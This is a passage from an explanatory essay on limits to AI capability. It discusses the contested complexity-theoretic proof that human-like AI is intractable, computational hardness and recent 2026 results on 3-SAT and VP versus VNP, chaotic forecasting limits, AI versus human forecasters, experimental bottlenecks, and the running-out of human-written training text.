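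They describe the result as a formal proof, but it depends on the unproved assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time if they may make random choices and occasionally err. This assumption implies P ≠ NP and is also widely believed. P ≠ NP alone is not quite enough because the procedure relies on random samples and has a small chance of error. The proof does not require the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis, the claim that one particular problem in NP takes exponential time. Without that hypothesis, however, NP-hardness implies only that the work grows faster than any polynomial, which may be much slower than the exponential growth of the salad example.

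### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the reduction fails because it never connects Perfect-vs-Chance to human behaviour. His criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof.

He first applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, instead of human behaviour. The situation is now a photograph, encoded as a string of bits, and the appropriate behaviour is to give the right label. The proof still works, because it never uses any fact about people. It would then imply that no fast method can learn to label the photographs even slightly better than chance, but in 2012 a neural network labelled them with great success.

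A defender of the proof could reply that the network succeeded by luck at an intractable task. Guerzhoy therefore gives a second example, learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A few lines of code can do this, and a learner can pick it up from examples. The proof would also imply that this task is intractable, so it cannot show that any particular learning task is hard.

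He traces the trouble to the letter D, which stands for two different distributions. In the description of Ingenia's task it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on those other distributions, in which case running it on them in step 2 would give no useful answer.

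The appendix to the proof avoids this gap by requiring M to work "regardless of the distribution". The reduction is then valid, but it shows that no fast method can learn every distribution that a fast program can sample from. Computer scientists have accepted a result of this kind since Leslie Valiant's work on learning theory in 1984. Van Rooij and her co-authors need the much stronger claim that every fast method fails to learn human behaviour in particular.

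This also undermines the inference from Ingenia's problem to the real one. Her task is easier than that of real engineers because she has perfect data and a low standard for success, but harder because she must be ready for any distribution rather than just one. The difficulty of her problem is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of theirs.

### Worst cases and actual cases

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard, no fast algorithm solves every instance of it, but many instances may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether all the constraints in a list of constraints on yes-or-no variables can hold at once. A dinner host might require that Anna or Ben comes, that Ben or Chloe stays away, and so on. The general problem is NP-hard, but a fast algorithm can always solve it when each constraint mentions at most two guests.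 Proving that satisfiability is NP-hard therefore doesn't show whether a particular guest list is hard to draw up.

Learning from data widens the gap, because a learner faces typical samples, not the hardest ones anyone could construct. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* that researchers have struggled for this reason to derive limits on statistical learning from worst-case assumptions.

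An even more basic obstacle is that a very fast "learning method" exists for any single distribution that some program imitates well, which is to ignore the data and print that program. Even if nobody knows which program to print, the method exists, so no proof can rule out every fast method. Complexity theory can show only that a method fails somewhere in a family of problems too large for anyone to build in all the answers beforehand, and human behaviour, as a single distribution, is not such a family.

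The difficulty also depends on the length limit. Hirahara points out that the standard method for solving simultaneous equations easily finds a rule to fit the examples in his construction, but deciding whether a program shorter than the limit can express the rule is hard. In the perfect case, the rule adds up certain bits of the string and outputs whether the total is odd or even. Recording which bits to add takes about one bit of program for each bit of input, and a learner allowed that much space could predict nearly every label.

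Ingenia could therefore avoid these particular hard cases by using slightly more memory. Large neural networks already take up trillions of bits, and their developers have no reason to insist on the shortest possible program. Other distributions are probably hard to learn even with no limit on program length, but according to Hirahara, the known arguments for this rely on cryptographic assumptions, and there are fundamental obstacles to deriving it from NP-hardness.

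### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorems

No method can learn everything, so a successful learner needs an inductive bias, a set of built-in assumptions that make some patterns easier for it to learn than others. The no-free-lunch theorems explain this need because they show that no learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

For example, suppose a learner must predict a label, 0 or 1, for strings of three bits. There are eight such strings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them. Once the learner has seen the labels of six strings, four of the 256 labellings fit what it has seen. For each of the two unseen strings, two of these four give the label 0 and two give the label 1. If all labellings are equally likely, the learner can do no better than guess, however much it computes. It can do better only if some labellings are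 more likely than others and it favours the more likely ones.

Convolutional neural networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012, favour patterns that are common in photographs. They apply the same small filters across the whole image, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it elsewhere. This design suits photographs because objects look much the same wherever they appear, but it would be useless for arbitrary strings of bits.

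The AI researcher François Chollet has used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence has to work only in worlds with some regularity. People can function on the Moon, where they did not evolve, because learning from past experience works there too. They would do badly in a universe whose future bore no simple relation to its past, but no machine will have to operate in one.

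Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. Sentences follow grammar, and chess players obey the rules of chess. The distributions in the Ingenia Theorem include vast numbers that nobody could mistake for human behaviour, such as those that treat gibberish as a normal reply. Ingenia may use any learning method, but this freedom helps less than it seems to, because even a method whose inductive bias suits people must also handle distributions that the bias does not fit.

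None of this proves that people can find a good enough inductive bias. Guerzhoy concedes that they may never find one that leads to human-level ability, and says he has not proved the opposite of the Ingenia Theorem.

### The best defence

The best defence of the theorem is that human behaviour may be nearly arbitrary. According to van Rooij and colleagues, human intelligence is domain-general, meaning that people can use any belief to solve any new problem. With pen and paper, they can in principle carry out any computation. If so, the distribution of human behaviour might contain problems as hard as those in Perfect-vs-Chance.

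Guerzhoy replies that people who follow complicated procedures usually write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees these steps has a much easier task. People also mostly follow procedures that somebody has already described, often in computer code that a learner could study. A learner that saw only the inputs and outputs might fail, but such failures need not be interesting. For example, no learner can predict messages encrypted with a secret random key as long as the message, but people without the key can't predict them either, and nobody regards this as a limit on human-like intelligence.

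The same goes for Perfect-vs-Chance. If somebody tells a person the hidden rule, the rule becomes part of the situation, and the learner only has to learn to follow instructions. If nobody does, most people will guess, so a machine that guesses will be just as human-like.

Van Rooij and her co-authors also argue that AI systems confirm the theorem. In their view, these systems seem human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones, and they will be wrong in exponentially many situations however much developers improve them. They add that building human abilities one at a time would not help, because putting the parts back together would be intractable.

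But the theorem's standard for success is only slightly above chance. Almost every possible string of characters is an inappropriate reply to a given question, so a chatbot that replied appropriately one time in a hundred would easily meet this standard, and present chatbots do far better than that. This does not strictly refute the theorem, which describes what happens as situations become more complex without limit. The theorem therefore does not specify the level of complexity at which AI systems should start to fail, and human situations may lie well below it.

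### Evolution and learning from data

Guerzhoy argues that evolution poses a dilemma for physicalists. If producing organisms with human-level language is intractable, either P = NP or evolution succeeded by an exponentially unlikely accident. Van Rooij and colleagues answer part of this well by claiming only that a human mind is hard to find, while allowing that it may be easy to run. Similarly, a safe's combination takes seconds to use but might take years to guess.

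Evolution also faced a different problem from Ingenia's. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes the brain's algorithm, which turns perceptions into actions, from natural selection, which changes that algorithm over generations. Natural selection had no record of human behaviour to imitate. It kept whatever survived and reproduced over hundreds of millions of years, and any other intelligent species would have counted as a success as much as ours. The evolution of people therefore does not show that engineers can get the same result by learning from samples of human behaviour.

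This defence works only if the theorem is about imitation. "Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" makes the broader claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable, whatever means Ingenia uses. If that were true, evolution's success would need the explanation that Guerzhoy finds implausible. If the claim covers only the imitation of human data, it does not apply to reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and reward. Developers who use reinforcement learning want a machine that gets good results, whether or not people would get them in the same way, so their task is closer to evolution's than to Ingenia's.

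Children are a harder case for the theorem, because each child learns to behave appropriately in an enormous range of human situations from a couple of decades of experience. Some physical process can therefore learn human behaviour from a feasible amount of data. Evolution has given children's brains a powerful inductive bias, and van Rooij and her co-authors could reply that finding this starting point is the intractable part. But their theorem does not address how hard it is to find a good learner.

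Van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in a 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, where they predict that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. The article relies on the earlier proof and gives no new reason to think that human behaviour is as hard to learn as an arbitrary distribution.

### What a repaired proof would need

A repaired proof would first need a precise definition of human-like behaviour. D now stands for whatever people do, and nobody can derive a theorem from that. The definition would have to describe a family of possible human distributions, because complexity theory cannot show that a single one is hard, and it would have to exclude distributions that no human population could produce. Requiring that a fast program can generate the samples is far too weak, although van Rooij has suggested, in a post that Guerzhoy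 cites, that this requirement is significant.

A repaired proof would have to turn every instance of a hard problem into a distribution of things that people might plausibly do, such that learning to imitate those people would reveal the answer. Step 1 of the present reduction only relabels strings as situations. The result would also have to hold for learners with an inductive bias suited to human behaviour, since engineers will try to build such learners.

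Another approach would be to show that some part of human behaviour is unlearnable, without having to define all of it. But it is easy to choose a part that no learner could learn, as in the example of the encrypted messages. The part would have to matter in its own right, and the proof would have to give the learner access to everything that helps people do it.

Van Rooij and her co-authors claim that learning human-like ability from data would take so many resources that it is impossible in practice. Their theorem supports only the much weaker claim that a learner with no suitable assumptions about its subject cannot learn human-like behaviour from a feasible amount of data.

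## Problems that stay hard for any intelligence

The proof about Dr Ingenia concerned how hard it is to build a capable machine. Other arguments assume the machine exists and concern what it could do. Some problems may need more computing than anyone will ever have, some systems may be impossible for anyone to predict, and some facts may be discoverable only through slow experiments. These limits apply to people too, so they are an obstacle to general superhuman capability only where the best humans are already close to them.

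### Hardness as a technical notion

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, thinks debates about superintelligence use the wrong concept. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that intelligence has no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about it or calculate what it makes possible. This is not quite right, since the Legg–Hutter score is a formal definition and theorems about it exist. But no computer can calculate the score, and it gives little information about any particular task.

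Hardness, by contrast, is defined for particular problems. A proof of hardness covers every algorithm for a problem, so it holds however clever the designer is. Adams concludes that hard problems will limit a superintelligence as they limit us. He also suggests that people who worry about AI should build barriers out of such problems, as cryptographers do when they design ciphers that nobody can break without solving one.

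The standard example of a hard problem is 3-SAT, the dinner host's problem with up to three guests in each constraint. With n guests there are 2ⁿ guest lists, and the host wants to know whether any of them satisfies every constraint. The best method known in mid-2026 goes through the guests in random order. If the constraints already settle whether a guest comes, the method follows them, and otherwise it tosses a coin. Repeated enough times, it finds a valid list, if there is one, in about 1.307ⁿ steps. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, researchers refined this idea for 25 years, and every gain since 2005 has been in the fourth decimal place of the base or beyond.

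A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second completes about 3 × 10²⁵ steps in a year. That is enough for 219 guests, because 1.307²¹⁹ is about 3 × 10²⁵. A million such computers could handle 271 guests. Multiplying the computing power by M adds log M / log 1.307 guests, so doubling it adds fewer than three. More hardware therefore barely helps with the worst cases, and an AI would need a better algorithm to do much better.

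### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many theorists assumed that no algorithm could solve 3-SAT in many fewer than 1.307ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Since 1.307ⁿ is 2^(0.386n), the hypothesis left room to lower the 0.386, but not all the way to zero.

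On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and both companies produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog that he writes with Bill Gasarch. Leaving aside a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes

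2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where O hides a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. Theorists call such an algorithm subexponential.

A subexponential algorithm can still be far slower than a polynomial one. With 10,000 guests, a polynomial algorithm that takes n³ steps needs 10¹², which a laptop can do in minutes. A subexponential algorithm that takes 2^√n steps needs 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and the new algorithm is much slower than that one. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the fraction would equal 1 for 65,536 guests and would not fall to one half until there were 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

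In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien found that the faster of the two versions of the algorithm in OpenAI's paper is an exhaustive search whenever there are fewer than 2^131,071 variables and constraints, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any problem that fits into a computer's memory, the new algorithm therefore tries every possibility and is slower than the old coin-tossing method. A million times more computing still adds only about 52 guests.

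The refutation matters more for theory. It also overturns the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said roughly that as constraints mention more guests, the time needed approaches that of checking all 2ⁿ lists. Theorists had proved that many other problems are hard if one of these hypotheses is true, and those results now have a false premise. For example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that nobody could find k people in a network of n who are all friends with each other much faster than by trying every group, which takes about nᵏ steps. Fortnow points out that this may still be true, but the hypothesis is no longer a reason to believe it.

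The new algorithm does not help with every problem in NP either. The best exact algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a list of cities, still take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities. Translating the problem into 3-SAT doesn't help because the usual translation has a variable for each pairing of a city with a position in the tour. A tour of 100 cities becomes a formula with at least 10,000 variables, and even with the new algorithm's modest saving, solving that formula would take more steps than solving the original problem directly.

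Adams's argument does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and nothing that anyone wants to compute has become easier in practice. But his confidence that hardness is settled mathematics looks less secure now that machines have discovered that a limit theorists had built on for 27 years does not exist.

### P versus NP

Adams relies on the weaker conjecture that P ≠ NP, which is still open. Fortnow believes it, but writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good approach.

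Others are less sure that a proof is so far off. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which theorists have regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. The theorem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both add up every product that takes one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer work out the determinant quickly. The theorem establishes that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute it for grids of every size.

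This is a proved limit of the kind Adams has in mind, and it applies to every designer of such methods, but it is very weak. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound as 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, where Ω hides a constant. If that constant is 1, a grid with 1,000 rows requires at least about 3 million operations. The best known method needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and nobody knows where the true minimum lies between those two numbers.

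In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96%.

Whether P equals NP matters less for AI than these odds suggest. Fortnow notes that even if P equals NP, the algorithm that proves it could be too slow to use. If P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on all the problems people care about.

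### Good answers to hard problems

Proofs of hardness concern exact answers to the worst cases, and people rarely need those. For the travelling salesman problem, programs have found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that is less than 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. No intelligence could shorten that tour by more than 0.05%, but that is because existing methods already come so close to the optimum.

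Worst cases may also be rare. Fortnow's example of a hard problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. In an arbitrary network as large as Facebook's, the search seems hopeless. But anyone with fewer than 299 friends cannot belong to such a group, so a program can delete those people and repeat until everyone left has at least 299 friends among those remaining. Facebook also limits people to 5,000 friends, so the program only has to search within one person's friends at a time. This can still be difficult, but it is a vastly smaller problem.

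The same is true of 3-SAT. By the calculation above, an instance with 219 variables would take an enormous computer a year. In 2016, however, a program solved an instance with thousands of variables in about two days on a supercomputer. The question was whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² fall into the same group. The numbers up to 7,824 can be split this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. Like most instances that arise in practice, this one had structure that the program could exploit.

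Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always make a problem easier. In a 3-SAT problem where every constraint involves exactly three guests, each constraint rules out one of the eight possible combinations for its guests, so a random guest list satisfies 7/8 of the constraints on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even when a perfect list exists. So for some problems, guaranteeing an answer slightly better than a random one is as hard as guaranteeing a perfect one. But this is also a worst-case result.

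Hardness does not stop machines from beating people. Deciding who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to boards of any size, provably takes exponential time, whether or not P = NP. Computers still play chess far better than any human. The difficulty rules out perfect play on large boards, but computers don't need perfect play to beat humans, who are far from perfect themselves.

Adams's proposal for barriers has a related problem. Breaking a good cipher is hard, but an attacker can often get around it by stealing the key or finding a flaw in the surrounding software. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, each of which would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more.

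### The test case of mathematical proof

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, the philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo apply the hardness argument to a task where its prediction can be checked. The task is to decide whether a given statement follows from given axioms. For axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no algorithm can do this in every case. Even for some much simpler theories, the task is impractical. In the 1970s Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin studied statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can decide all of these, but some fairly short ones need impossibly long calculations. Dean and Naibo conclude that settling significant open questions would remain inherently difficult for machines.

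Dean and Naibo supported this with the record at the time. Most of the questions that automated methods had settled were ones a search could answer by finding an example. No search can confirm a statement about all whole numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture, by checking them one at a time. Dean and Naibo knew of no significant open question of that form that a machine had resolved. In a footnote, they noted that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, can be put in that form.

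In November 2026, an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis. The theorems that Dean and Naibo cite are still true because they cover every possible statement, while mathematicians care about a tiny and unusual selection. People tend to ask questions that connect to existing ideas, and these may be much more likely than others to have proofs of manageable length. Dean and Naibo had written that enough successes on the cases that matter could make their argument obsolete.

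Computational hardness supports only a narrow impossibility claim. If P ≠ NP, no machine will solve the worst cases of many problems exactly in any reasonable time. The same limit applies to people, so it gives no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

### How errors grow

Other limits come from missing information. In a chaotic system, two situations that start almost identically soon become completely different, so a tiny error in measuring the present ruins a forecast of the distant future. While errors are small, they typically double in a fixed time d. An initial error E₀ then grows after time t to

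E(t) = E₀ · 2^(t/d)

If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches E_max, it lasts for

T = d · log₂(E_max / E₀)

If errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days and the initial error is a hundredth of what would make the forecast useless, the forecast lasts for 1.5 × log₂ 100, or about 10 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would extend it to 15 days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate to 25 days. Each extra five days requires another tenfold improvement. These figures are realistic. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggested that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would add up to five days to forecasts of daily weather outside the tropics.

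The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the formula implies. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. Suppose observers keep halving the size of the smallest feature they can measure. In a turbulent fluid, theory suggests that each halving adds only about 0.63 times as much forecasting time as the one before. The total gain from endless halvings is 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ..., or about 2.7 times the gain from the first. Perfecting the measurements would therefore add only a finite number of days, and Lorenz's estimate became the familiar limit of about two weeks for weather forecasts.

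Vonich and Hakim (2025) tested the two-week limit on weather forecasting with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They adjusted the starting conditions for forecasts of 2020 until the forecasts matched what had happened. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days. They concluded that two weeks is not a firm limit.

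The adjustments used knowledge of the later weather, which no forecaster has. Some of them probably compensated for flaws in GraphCast rather than correcting the measurements, since the same starting conditions reduced another machine-learning model's errors by at most 21%. Such models may also be unable to reveal the limit at all. Selz and Craig (2023) gave a similar model starting conditions that differed by tiny amounts, and it failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors that detailed physical simulations show. Taken at face value, its results would imply that weather is predictable indefinitely. Lorenz's limit may be wrong, but results from a model that omits the cause of that limit are weak evidence against it.

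Daily weather forecasts are now useful for about ten days, so if the limit is two weeks, they can be extended by roughly four more. Machines can still improve forecasts within that range. GraphCast outperformed the leading physics-based system on about 90% of the measures in its original evaluation, although both started from similar measurements. An AI might also design better instruments, but because of the logarithm in the formula, even dramatic improvements in measurement would extend forecasts only slightly.

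### Predicting people's lives

Social outcomes may be unpredictable without being chaotic in this mathematical sense. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. Researchers received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years up to the child's ninth birthday, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers revealed the outcomes for half the families so that teams could train their models, and held back the rest for testing.

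The 160 teams that submitted valid entries used many methods, including advanced machine learning. The organisers scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple statistical model based on the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth and a measure related to the outcome from when the child was nine.

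The low scores may be partly due to luck, such as a car accident or an inspiring teacher. The data might also have omitted things that somebody could have measured, and about 2,100 families is a small sample for learning subtle patterns in nearly 13,000 variables. A superintelligence with the same data would also face the first two obstacles. It might overcome the small sample by using knowledge of how families work from elsewhere, which the simplest machine-learning methods could not do. The challenge is good evidence that those data contain little that is easy to extract, but much weaker evidence about what anyone could predict from better data.

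### AI and expert forecasters

Forecasts of world events allow a direct comparison between machines and the best humans. Researchers often score them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the event's true probability, given everything that anyone could know, is p, the expected score is

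p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the lowest average score any forecaster can get, and the second is the penalty for misjudging the probability. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the first term is 0.21, and forecasting 60% adds only 0.01. On uncertain questions, an excellent forecaster and a good one therefore get nearly the same average score.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) includes a table of earlier results in which machines trailed human forecasters in 2024. On ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with people, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of forecasting) scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best language models between 0.122 and 0.136, where lower scores are better.

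By summer 2026 the gap between AI and human forecasters had almost closed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the group behind ForecastBench found the best AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the machines' main advantage is thoroughness. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia, and he estimates that such systems do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

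The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the teams are equal, and a negative score means the professionals are ahead. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the AI team scored −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

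The tie may mean that the AI systems are passing the human level as they improve, or that both teams are close to the limit set by chance, so neither can pull far ahead. The contest results don't yet show which explanation is right.

Football gives some support to the second. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared language models with bookmakers on 104 matches, using a Brier score covering win, draw and loss, where lower is better. Giving each result a probability of one third would score 0.667. The best model scored 0.497, and the bookmakers' final odds, with their profit margin removed, scored 0.498. Bookmakers have spent decades and a great deal of money learning to predict football, and a machine using very different methods was almost exactly as accurate. That suggests little more can be predicted from public information, although both forecasters could be missing the same things.

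On other questions, machines may have more room to improve on human forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Another founder told him that an AI was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both founders, though he grants that the stock-market result on its own could be luck. If the gains last, human forecasts have much more error than the unavoidable minimum, at least on the questions these systems choose to bet on. But founders with spectacular results are the ones who mention them, and a system can profit on a neglected market without being able to beat experts on the questions they study most.

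Irreducible uncertainty limits how far any machine can outperform humans at some tasks. No machine will be much better than the best humans at predicting football, and none will be better at all at predicting a fair roulette wheel. Such tasks could keep a machine from being far ahead at everything, but this would be little help to its competitors, because they face the same uncertainty.

### Facts that only experiments can supply

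Some facts stay unknown until somebody runs an experiment, even though they are neither hard to compute nor unpredictable. Genewein and colleagues list this need for experiments among the limits on any superintelligence. When nobody can simulate a process accurately enough, as with living organisms, economies and the weather, even a fast thinker has to wait for it to happen in real time. They note that chemical reactions have their own speeds, and that moving and assembling matter takes time and energy.

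The effect on research is easy to calculate. If a fraction w of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking, a machine that thinks f times as fast completes the project faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/f)

Suppose a project takes ten years, four spent thinking and six spent waiting. A machine that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish the thinking in about two weeks, but the project would still take just over six years, making it only 1.66 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise this to only 1.67.

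This calculation assumes that a better thinker needs the same experiments, which is often false. Suppose one of a million water samples is contaminated, and a test that takes a day can detect contamination in any mixture of samples. Testing the samples one at a time would take 500,000 tests on average. A cleverer researcher would number the samples in binary, with 20 digits each, and prepare 20 mixtures. The first would contain a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a little of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each test gives one digit of the contaminated sample's number, and all 20 tests can run on the same day.

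No intelligence could guarantee identifying one sample among a million with fewer than 20 yes-or-no tests, because 19 results have only 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible combinations. Nor could anyone get the answer in less than a day. The need for experiments therefore sets a minimum number of tests and a minimum time, and how much a machine could improve on the best humans depends on how far they are from those minimums.

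In some fields the limit is far off. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so a machine that could pick the successful ones in advance would save most of the effort. Past experiments can also replace new ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and it now predicts in minutes structures that might otherwise take a laboratory months or years to determine.

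Some tasks have a minimum duration that is hard to shorten. A trial of whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes five years, unless some earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, reliably predicts the result. Finding out whether such a sign is reliable takes long trials too. Running many trials at once can answer more questions, but it doesn't make each trial shorter.

The limit also varies greatly between subjects. Mathematics needs no laboratory, which may be one reason AI has advanced so fast there. Biology and the social sciences depend on slow experiments. Genewein and colleagues expect the speed of physical testing to limit how quickly AI can improve its own hardware. They add that even though such limits exist, it is still hard to say whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is out of reach.

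The need for experiments supports a claim about how long discoveries take. It is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would make a century of medical progress in a few months, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the machine would choose experiments better than any human scientist and so learn more from each year of waiting.

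## The supply and content of human-made data

A machine can learn from what people have already found out and written down, so it does not have to run every experiment itself. Language models get most of their knowledge this way. In pretraining, the first stage of their development, they learn to predict the next piece of text in trillions of words from books, websites and computer code.

Sceptics have three worries about training machines on human-made data. People may not have written enough text to train larger and larger models. A machine that learns by imitating people may never become much better than they are, however much text it gets. And because machines need far more examples than people do, they may never learn skills that nobody has recorded in bulk.

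### When the text runs out

Developers want more text because of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to measurements of how a model's error falls as computing power, data or model size grows. The usual rule is that training is most efficient when a model is trained on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it learns. A token is a word or part of a word, about 0.8 English words on average. Under this rule, using a hundred times more computing power requires ten times more text.

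In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how long the supply would last. They used Google's index of about 250 billion pages as a stand-in for the public web. At roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. Treating each figure as a range gave a central estimate of 510 trillion.

Much of this text is repetitive or badly written, and Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, judged that only 10% to 40% of it was worth training on. But a model gains something from reading the same text again, which Epoch AI counted as multiplying the stock by between three and five. Keeping a fifth of the text and counting it three times gives about 300 trillion tokens. This matches Epoch AI's own figure, which has a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

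In 2024 the largest disclosed training set held about 15 trillion tokens, and training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years. In the full model, which also allows for limits on computing power, the most likely year is 2028, with an 80% chance of a date between 2026 and 2032.

These dates assume that developers follow the 20-token rule, but many train smaller models on much more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that the stock would run out by 2025 if developers used a hundred times more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that leading models are now trained on up to a hundred times the recommended number. The companies don't publish their figures, but some of them have probably already used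 most of the good public text.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured the error on its own computer code, so the result may not hold for other kinds of text.

Developers can stretch a fixed stock of text by training a larger model on it, going below the 20-token rule. Epoch AI estimated that this is equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains level off. Developers can also choose the text better. Patel and Han trained small models on each combination of published methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given test score 12-fold, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The gains from filtering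 a fixed collection are limited, however, and Patel and Han warn that they may be smaller for larger models, which have room to absorb mediocre text.

Finding more text is harder. Social media and messaging apps hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate users' privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues also calculated that paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

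The shortage is worse outside English. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that only 1.3% of global web content is in Chinese and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI. Models transfer much of what they learn between languages, so the shortage of Chinese text probably limits their knowledge of China more than their reasoning.

The argument from quantity supports a claim about the cost of one stage of training. The kind of text that drove progress until about 2024 is getting scarce, so further gains have to come from something more expensive or more inventive.

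### Training on machine-written text

The obvious substitute for human-made data is text written by models. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024. That comes to 36.5 trillion words a year, about three times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.

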